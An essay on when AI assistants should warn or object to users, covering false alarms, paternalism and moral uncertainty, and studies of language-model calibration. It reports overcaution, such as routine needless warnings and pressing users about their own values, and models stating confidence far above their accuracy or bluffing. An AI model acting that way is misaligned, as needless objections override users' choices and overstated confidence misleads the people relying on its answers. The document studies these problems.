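Chatbot users seldom get enough warnings of one kind to learn how often they are false. If an assistant warns firmly when the chance of harm is 0.5%, a user would have to receive 139 such warnings before it was more likely than not that at least one was correct. At one a month, that would take more than eleven years. Someone who asks about wild mushrooms twice in their life can't learn from experience whether such warnings are right 0.5% or 5% of the time. People who throw their mushrooms away usually never find out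 whether the warning was right.

This is a good reply for rare and specific dangers, but it has two weaknesses. People may be affected by a false-alarm ratio without knowing what it is, as Trainor's survey suggests. They may also treat warnings about different things as one kind. At the rate in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, someone who asks ChatGPT Health about five minor complaints would be told to get needless care about three times. That could make "see a doctor" sound routine, and the user may then take a warning about a blood clot less seriously.

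We don't know how far distrust spreads from warnings about one danger to warnings about another, because the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from people who heard repeated warnings about the same danger. But if it does spread, routine cautions probably cause most of it, because there are so many of them. An assistant could cut those and still warn firmly about a mushroom that might be a death cap.

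Regular foragers are an exception, because they get many warnings of the same kind. Suppose a forager sends 20 baskets of apparent chanterelles in a season, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing something deadly. The chance that all 20 are harmless is 98%. An assistant that objected firmly every time would almost certainly have been wrong every time, and the forager might stop reading before sending a basket that really did look like death caps. If each basket had a 5% chance of being deadly, the chance that all 20 were harmless would be only 36%, and the assistant should stay firm even if the forager is tired of the warnings.

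## Doubt about facts and doubt about values

An expert can examine mushrooms and show that a warning about them was a false alarm, but nobody can check in that way a warning that pottery isn't worth the loss of a secure job.

Factual uncertainty is doubt about what is true or what will happen. Evaluative uncertainty is doubt about what is good, right or worth choosing, and it can remain even when someone knows all the facts. To tell them apart, imagine watching a complete film of the user's future for each choice, including everything the user feels. If the films would settle the doubt, it is factual. They would show, for example, whether the potter's money runs out. But if one shows a contented office worker who owns a house and the other shows a potter who loves the work and worries about the rent, a viewer might still not know whether security is worth more than vocation.

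An assistant can easily confuse doubt about facts with doubt about values, because much of its apparent doubt about values is doubt about what the user cares about, which is a matter of fact. For example, it may not know whether a potter minds being poor, but the potter probably knows, and the assistant can ask. Its doubt is about values only if it is unsure whether the potter's priorities are good.

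| Case | Facts about the plan | Facts about the user | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | Are these death caps? | How much do they want this dinner? | Hardly any, at a 5% risk |
| Traveller | Is there a clot, and would it reach the lungs? | Why are they flying? | Is a parent's funeral worth a 1% chance of disaster? |
| Career changer | Will the money run out? | Would they rather be poor than bored? | Is security worth more than vocation? |

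### Why each doubt is a reason to hold back

On a question of fact, the assistant may know more than the user. A potter, for example, may have met only potters who still have a stall at the market, while the assistant has also read about the ones who gave up. If the assistant is unsure, it needs more evidence, such as a bank statement or a season of weekend sales. Its objection should get firmer or softer as the evidence comes in.

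The user has an authority that the assistant lacks on what makes the user's own life go well, however confident the assistant is. If a better photograph takes the assistant from 60% to 99% sure that some mushrooms are death caps, it has even more reason to be firm. But if reading some philosophy gives it the same increase in confidence that security matters more than vocation, it has no more right to press the potter than before.

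The assistant should separate its worry about facts from its worry about values. If a potter has $14,000 saved and will spend $2,000 a month more than the pots bring in, the money will run out in seven months. If the potter hasn't worked this out, the assistant should put it at the top of the reply. Whether pottery is worth that risk is a question of values, which the assistant can ask about or leave alone.

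Philosophers explain the user's authority in two ways. One is that people usually know their own lives best, which the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists as the "best judge argument". The other is that people have a right to run their own lives. Arneson (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, describes this as a right that interference violates even if it makes things go better. Gerald Dworkin, in an essay also called *Paternalism*, finds both kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill and points out that an argument from good consequences can establish only a presumption against interfering.

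Suppose a potter has already left three jobs for three vocations and regretted it each time. That record is a good reason to doubt that the potter is the best judge of what to do next, but it doesn't affect the potter's right to choose. The assistant can bring up the record, which is a fact, and should still accept the potter's answer.

Pressing someone about values may also do a kind of harm that correcting their facts doesn't. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide a person's autonomy in a particular area into skill at making informed judgments and the ability to form values that are really their own. They argue that AI advice can shift people's values without their noticing. An accurate figure for the potter's savings helps the potter make an informed judgment, but if the assistant praises security in every conversation, the potter may end up with the assistant's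 values.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, with no time for a warning. Mill thinks a bystander may seize the walker and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the walker doesn't desire to fall into the river. The walker is wrong about the bridge, and the bystander is acting on the walker's own values.

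Mill then considers a bridge that might collapse but isn't certain to. Only the walker can judge whether the reason for crossing justifies the risk, so other people should warn the walker but not use force. Doubt about a fact has created a question of value, because almost no reason is good enough for crossing a bridge that will certainly collapse. If the chance of collapse is 1%, it may be worth crossing to reach a sick child but not to get a better view of the river. The traveller's flight is similar, since a doctor can estimate the danger but can't decide how much it matters to be at the funeral.

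In his example, Mill rules out physical force but leaves open how firm a warning should be. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A user who wants a resignation letter at two in the morning, an hour after a row with the boss, may well be unable to reflect properly, so it seems fair for the assistant to press advice such as "I'd sleep on this before sending it."

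The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Mill's bridge to explain soft and hard paternalism. Suppose the walker speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back just long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, then let them cross if they do. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop them even if they know.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing people from harming themselves is a good reason for a criminal law only when their choices aren't substantially voluntary. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarizes an earlier essay in which Feinberg also lets the state step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

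These theories are about what the state may forbid, while an assistant that objects leaves the user free to go ahead. Even so, a firm objection that makes sure the user knows about the danger is somewhat like briefly holding the walker's arm. An assistant that keeps objecting after the user has understood and decided is closer to a hard paternalist, though far milder than any law.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg argued that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more sure we should be that it is voluntary. This applies to a forager who replies "cook them anyway". Few people would knowingly take a 1 in 20 chance of eating death caps for one dinner, so the forager may think death caps cause only a bad stomach ache. The assistant should repeat that they can destroy the liver. A potter who replies "I'd rather be poor" has given a reason that plenty of people act on, so the assistant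 has much less to check.

### Treating moral doubt like any other doubt

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord deny that doubts about values need fundamentally different treatment. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that someone who is torn between moral views should, where the views can be compared, maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a particular view. Let *C*(*T*) be the person's confidence in view *T*, and *W*(*a*, *T*) the choiceworthiness of act *a* if *T* is correct. The expected choiceworthiness of *a* is then

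the sum, over every *T*, of *C*(*T*) × *W*(*a*, *T*)

This is the expected value formula with moral views in place of possible outcomes.

One of their examples adapts Frank Jackson's case of the doctor with three drugs. A doctor has a single dose for a human and a chimpanzee with the same illness, and she knows exactly what it will do. The full dose would restore half the human's wellbeing or all of the chimpanzee's, and splitting it would restore slightly less than half of each patient's. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's wellbeing matters as much as a human's and that it doesn't matter at all. If full wellbeing is worth 100 and splitting the dose restores 49 to each, treating either patient alone has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, and splitting has 73.5. Splitting isn't the best choice on either view, but it seems clearly right for someone who doesn't know which view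 is true.

The same method applies to doubts about what makes a good life. Suppose the potter will certainly love the work and certainly scrape by on very little, so no facts are in doubt. Leaving is worse than staying by 4 if security matters more, and better by 6 if vocation matters more. An assistant that is 70% confident that security matters more would calculate 0.7 × −4 + 0.3 × 6, which is −1, and advise against leaving. The break-even point is 60%, the same as the threshold for a firm warning when *B* is 6, *L* is 4 and firmness has no downside. Under this method, 70% confidence in a value counts as much as 70% confidence in a fact.

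But it is hard to see where the 4 and the 6 come from. No measurement shows that losing security matters two thirds as much on one view of life as gaining a vocation does on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that some views can't be compared, and for those cases they propose procedures that resemble voting.

The method could also produce a great many objections. If an assistant is 10% confident that killing lambs for food is gravely wrong, it has much the same reason to object to a request for lamb curry as to the forager's recipe. It could object to having children on similar grounds, since a few philosophers think that is wrong. Checking the assistant's calibration wouldn't help, because that requires verifiable answers. Most people who cook lamb know where it comes from, so a firm objection would pressure them without telling them much.

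Maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't always favor pressing the potter, though, because the assistant can also be unsure whether pressing is right. If a firm objection changes the decision one time in five, as before, its expected benefit is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. Suppose the assistant is 20% confident that pressing an adult about how to live wrongs them, and that this wrong is as bad as a loss of 2. The expected wrong is then 0.4, which is greater than the expected benefit, so the assistant should object softly. The method can favor deferring to users, but not regardless of how confident the assistant is or how much is at stake.

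Brian Weatherson argues against the whole approach in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). He says a good person cares about particular things, such as a friend's welfare, rather than about doing whatever turns out to be right. So a small chance that an act is wrong needn't count the way a small chance of killing someone does. His argument supports treating doubt about facts and doubt about values differently, but it seems too strong for a potter who sincerely doesn't know what to want. The potter may only be able to weigh both views.

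### When the user's authority runs out

Some philosophers think people can be mistaken about what is good for them even when they have all the facts. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what those people want. If such a theory is true, the assistant might know better than the potter what is good for the potter.

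The assistant can conclude little from that possibility. Objective lists often include goods such as developing one's abilities, and pottery develops them. If a list includes both security and skilled work, the assistant can't tell from it which to give up. The right balance probably depends on how talented the potter is and how badly debt would affect them, and the potter is likely to know more about both. Even if the assistant were right about what is good for the potter, it would still have to explain why that entitles it to keep pressing. Not everyone would find this difficult. Pope quotes the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who think that doing good is sometimes reason enough to restrict autonomous choices.

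The objectivist view is more useful when one option would be bad for almost anyone. In a question from Cahyono and Subramanian's study of life decisions, a user asks whether to break up with a partner who constantly belittles and humiliates them and tries to control what they do. An objectivist can say that this relationship is bad for the user even if they have come to accept it. Telling them plainly to leave seems right, although the study's rubric counts such directness as less safe. The assistant hardly needs a theory of wellbeing here, because the user evidently dislikes the treatment and has asked for advice.

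Users also can't accept risks on behalf of other people. A forager who plans to serve the mushrooms to guests is risking the lives of people who haven't been told how likely the mushrooms are to be poisonous, so the assistant should be firmer than it would be with someone dining alone. A potter with two children is also deciding for them. Parents can reasonably choose to live on less, so a lower income doesn't necessarily wrong the children, but the potter can't answer a question about how the family will pay the rent with "it's my life".

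OpenAI seems reluctant to have its models object on behalf of third parties, at least in one example from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions heavy regulation and proceeds with the plan, while the rejected one insists on an ethical justification first. The user presumably knows that smoking kills, so a lecture would add little. The approved reply is also easier to defend if smokers accept the risk for themselves, but many start young and find it very hard to stop.

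### Regret and experiences that change people

Whether the potter will regret leaving is a question of fact about the potter's future values. The assistant may know something about it if it has read how other people felt after similar moves. How much that possible regret should count today is a question of value.

Predicted regret is a good guide when the person's values will stay the same. Someone who regrets an angry email the next morning has usually violated standards they already held, so an assistant can press that prediction much as it would press any other fact. But someone choosing between an office job and pottery might have different standards after twenty years of either. They could come to love security and be glad they stayed in the office, or come to despise office life and be just as glad they left.

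Elizabeth Harman argues, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), that being glad about a choice later doesn't show that it was right. A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be glad she had it, even though she would have done better to wait. For the same reason, it is doubtful that "you'll thank me later" could ever justify putting much pressure on the potter.

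L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests that people can't predict what the results of some choices will be like for them. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both. Would-be parents then can't tell how much they would value the life that follows, so they can't calculate its expected value. If they go by their present preferences, they are judging a life they will live with different ones. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like.

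If Paul is right, an assistant has little basis for telling people whether they would enjoy parenthood. Cahyono and Subramanian's questions include one from a user who believes a child would bring them immense joy and asks whether to start trying now. On her account, neither the user nor an assistant that disagreed would have good grounds for their view.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew keeps the calculation by treating how much someone will value a new life as one more unknown fact, which they can estimate from the experience of similar people. An assistant could be quite good at supplying such evidence. Paul worries that if people follow the statistics over their own sense of the future, the choice is less truly theirs. The potter's case is less extreme than parenthood, since weekend pottery gives some idea of the work, though not of depending on it for the rent.

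Paul's argument also weakens the idea that users are the best judges of their own lives, because nobody is a good judge of a life they can't imagine. But the assistant is no better a judge. In such cases, the user's authority has to come mainly from their right to choose, and the assistant's confidence doesn't override that right.

### What OpenAI asks for and what models do

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec distinguishes facts from values. By default, the assistant should answer factual questions from the best evidence, talk casually about matters of taste, and give background on most moral questions without taking a stance. If a user asks for its opinion, the assistant should frame the answer as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty".

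In one of the Spec's examples, a user has noticed a change in their feelings about a relationship. The approved reply invites them to think back to when things started to change, while the rejected reply tells them the relationship is over and it is time to move on. OpenAI's stated reason is the user's autonomy in big life decisions, which would apply no matter how sure the assistant was.

The rule about opinions suits the career changer well. "I'm not sure security matters more" sounds as if research could settle the question, while "I'd put security first, but that's just how I see it" lets the potter know it's an opinion. But the rule makes it awkward for an assistant to say that it is torn, even when that would be the most honest answer. It also fits badly with objectivism, which holds that an opinion about the good life can be wrong. The Spec lists several causes of uncertainty, such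 as outdated information and unpredictable events, but doesn't mention doubt about values. OpenAI recognizes the problem, since it wrote in 2026 that intelligence alone doesn't settle trade-offs in ethics.

The rule would do harm if an assistant treated a factual warning as an opinion, for example by telling the forager that eating wild mushrooms is a personal choice.

Researchers can also confuse the two kinds of doubt. In the multiple-choice part of Cahyono and Subramanian's study, the options ran from "Yes" to "No" with "Need more info" in the middle. None of the options fit a model that had enough facts but treated the choice as the user's to make.

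Their tests of social pressure are hard to interpret for the same reason. When the researchers wrote "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek moved towards "No" more than 70% of the time. That would be caving in on a factual question, but what the user wants is relevant to whether they should have a child, so some movement was reasonable. It is harder to excuse a model's change of answer about whether someone should quit their job to protect their health. The model first chose "Need more information", then switched to "Yes" after the researchers told it that most experts gave a different answer, without saying what that answer was.

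When the models wrote freely, DeepSeek asked six or more questions in 61% of its replies and o4-mini in 50.7%, while GPT-4o asked none in 42.3%. The models asked more questions about scenarios the researchers had ranked as more ambiguous (a correlation of 0.747). Questions about savings or priorities would help the potter, but the counts don't distinguish them from questions that just leave the problem to the user.

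*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on choices that are difficult mostly because of values. Each choice described two patients who needed the same kidney, giving their ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents. In nine of the 14 choices, the patients differed in only one of these respects, while the other five required trade-offs. Each model answered the full set 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Among the eight models with published figures, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

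This comparison doesn't show that the models were certain. The human figure measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have been certain. A model that only slightly preferred one patient could still choose that patient every time. The researchers reply that people would consult the same model repeatedly, so its lack of variety matters either way.

Adding the option to flip a coin gave a more direct test. The models seldom chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so far less than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with "I need more information", which expresses doubt about facts, and with judgments about values, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". The models rarely chose any of these either.

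Training can make a model express more doubt without teaching it when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions to either pick a patient or flip a coin. The models had never chosen the coin before training, but often did afterwards. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

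The models in the kidney study are all old now, and choosing between two strangers is different from advising someone about their own life. But if newer models are similarly decisive, a slight preference for security could lead an assistant to tell nearly every potter to keep their job. The advice would sound reasonable, and the potters couldn't tell that the assistant had found the options almost equally good.

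## How well language models know when they are right

A firm warning about the forager's mushrooms depends on the 5% figure, which the assistant has to estimate. A language model has no direct measure of how likely it is to be right. Researchers can estimate this likelihood in several ways, but the results often differ, and the model may state yet another figure in its reply.

A model's confidence estimates are much more reliable on some questions than on others. On short multiple-choice questions, the best models in one recent test judged their own answers about as well as a human volunteer. But when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its success on 87 open problems in mathematics, its estimates implied about 54 successes, and it solved 9.

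### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 50 meant a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. This works with any chatbot, but the number may partly reflect how the request is worded. It can also vary between runs, so *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, asked five times and took the average.

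Researchers can also measure a model's confidence using token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "B" a probability of 0.7 where the answer should go, 0.7 can serve as its confidence. This method is unreliable when the model reasons before answering, because once it has written "so the answer must be B", the next "B" is almost certain, however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but still compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models. They found that token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly less accurate.

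A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If a model names chanterelles nine times in ten, this method puts its confidence at 90%. But a model that has learned something false will keep repeating it, so you can't use agreement to tell knowledge from a consistent mistake.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. To do this, they need access to those activations and a set of questions with known answers. A probe trained on trivia may not work on questions about mushrooms.

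The forager can ask for a number or send the photograph again, but an ordinary chat window shows neither token probabilities nor activations.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant names ten mushrooms from photographs. It is 95% confident in each of five answers and gets four right. It is 85% confident in each of the other five and gets one right.

The assistant's discrimination is good, because it tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.8. Random confidence would give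 0.5, and perfect discrimination 1.

The model's calibration is very poor, because its average confidence is 90% and it got half the names wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 15 and 65 percentage points and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 40 points, or 0.4.

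The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The assistant's score is 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for five, 85% for five | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
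| 80% and 20% for the same groups | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Changing 95% to 80% and 85% to 20% fixes the calibration without affecting the discrimination. The last row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which mushrooms to eat. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of case to argue for measuring both calibration and discrimination.

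The Brier score has a useful property. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The expected Brier score has two parts, and the model's stated probability, *p*, affects only the second. That part is a penalty for misstating its confidence, and it is zero only when *p* equals the model's actual confidence, *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest probability gets the best expected score. The first part is small when the model has very good grounds for its answer, so a low Brier score can partly reflect knowledge rather than calibration.

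### Results for recent models

Confidence Bench has 200 private questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Its creators ran 15 models three times each, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

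| Model | Right answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The top models did well, but five of the 15 had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 someone would get by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, although it is newer than several models that beat it. Almost all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

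ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, but by ECE the volunteer did better and GPT-5 Standard was very slightly ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview probably owes part of its low Brier score to knowing more answers. One volunteer is also too few to show how well people in general would do.

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

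Those sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers wrote another set, LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and asks the model to guess the age at which they will die. It then asks how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. The models were 34.2% confident of being within one year, when the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

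Psychologists have long found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. A simple explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty. In the extreme case, someone who is always 80% confident will be overconfident on hard questions, where they get half right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get 95% right.

Most of the overconfidence on LifeEval came from the older chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was 79.8% confident on average, but its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was 53.4% confident, and its guesses had a 53.8% chance of being right. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability of being right averaged 0.94 across the five reasoning models and 0.48 across the other six.

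Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them to read values from chart images, using 34 questions in three versions each. GPT-5.6 Sol was 97.9% confident on average and 97.1% accurate. Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate but only 89.3% confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 97.8% confident but right 84.3% of the time, even though its preview version had one of the best scores on Confidence Bench, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

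GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect match on charts didn't carry over to much harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or they were faulty as written.

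On the remaining 87 problems, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so its estimates still helped identify the problems it was more likely to solve.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

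Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. But the design of the study probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A model that has to choose the problems it rates most likely to be solved will tend to choose ones it has overrated, and its ratings of the rest are unknown. The AUROC also depends on only nine successes, some of which were closely linked problems solved by the same argument. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

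A model's willingness to say "I don't know" is a cruder sign that it knows its limits. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 factual questions, measures this on a scale from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer isn't penalized. In November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. The new version leaves out questions that models had mastered, so it isn't easier.

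Part of this rise comes from models knowing more rather than guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. If the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. The same rate for Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%. A low rate can also be misleading. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declined to answer almost everything.

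### Whether the wording matches

People usually read sentences rather than percentages, so it matters whether a model's wording reflects its confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models that anyone can download. Another model rated how decisive each step of their written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these ratings with three estimates of internal confidence, based on token probabilities, hidden states (the model's internal activations) and repeated sampling. A step was "faithful" if its rating was close to the internal estimate.

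A model's wording can mislead even when it matches the model's internal confidence. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 76.2% of a set of legal questions and 6.3% of a set of very hard expert questions. The decisiveness of its wording was almost the same on both sets, at 0.67 and 0.68, and its confidence, measured by token probabilities, was also similar, at 0.67 and 0.73. On the hard questions, its wording matched its confidence fairly well, but both were far too high.

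Training can also make a model sound more cautious without making it less confident internally. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained further on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the extra training lowered the model's decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, as estimated from its hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The further-trained model used more hesitant and self-correcting phrases, apparently as a matter of style.

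Prompting the models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference. The three internal estimates were also inconsistent with each other. Over whole stretches of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated sampling. A model may not have a single internal level of confidence for its words to match.

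These results are less worrying for assistants than they might seem, because the researchers rated the reasoning and not the final reply. A model can express doubt for several pages and then give a clear, justified answer. Comparing the scales is also somewhat arbitrary, because a decisiveness of 0.8, which is based on how people perceive hedging, isn't obviously equivalent to 0.8 on a scale the researchers built from token probabilities.

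### Why models are overconfident

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. They point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. If developers keep training models to do well on such tests, the models learn to bluff, much as students do in exams.

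"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% sure. The paper doesn't claim that this would remove every error, since no pattern lets a model work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that appeared only once in its training text.

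Grading that rewards only right answers explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why they sound sure. A model could guess and write "10% confident" beside its answer without losing a point. But this grading doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Wang and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B this way and measured its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The model got more mathematics problems right, but its ECE on them fell only slightly, from 0.344 to 0.315. On other subjects, its ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515.

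Another possible cause of overconfidence is preference training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people like. If people like confident replies, the model learns to sound confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some evidence that post-training, the stage that includes preference training, worsens calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards, though preference training was only part of that stage. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Jixuan Leng and colleagues examined the mechanism more directly. They found that reward models, which developers train to imitate people's preferences, were biased towards replies with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer.

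Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, after preference training, language models could be better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number than when researchers used their token probabilities.

Some models also seem to have useful information about their errors that they leave out of their replies. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Google's small model Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57.2% right but stated almost complete confidence nearly every time. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the model's probability over possible first tokens of an answer did better, at 0.701, and a probe of its activations reached 0.805.

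The probe learned from 2,000 questions with known answers, so it shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model could have used it. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that signal is the number of correct answers, and counting them requires an answer key, which the forager doesn't have. The gap may be much smaller in larger models, since the best ones on Confidence Bench stated their confidence quite well.

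### Training and prompting for better confidence

If rewarding only right answers gives a model no reason to be honest about its confidence, developers can reward that too. One method, called RLCR, uses the Brier score. The model states a confidence *c* with each answer and receives

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% gets only −0.01. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the best *c* is *q*, and the expected reward is then *q*². That increases with *q*, so the model still does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

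Wang and colleagues found that this helps but leaves a good deal of overconfidence. Before training, the models they examined gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. A model trained by trial and error learns only from the outputs it produces, so the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model gives it. If it gives "20%" once in a thousand answers, training has few chances to reinforce that value, even though it would often have earned a better reward.

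Their solution, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples across the full range of confidence. They have it answer each question 50 times, then give each answer a confidence target halfway between its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate for that question. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one, which averages 60% over all 50. The model learns confidence from every example but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

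| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination also raised accuracy on mathematics from 59.3% to 67.2%. All the training problems were mathematical, but the ECE fell slightly more on other subjects than on mathematics. The AUROC improved much less on those other subjects, though. Their ECE of 0.182 is also still poor, which matters because an assistant gets many questions unlike those its developer trained it on.

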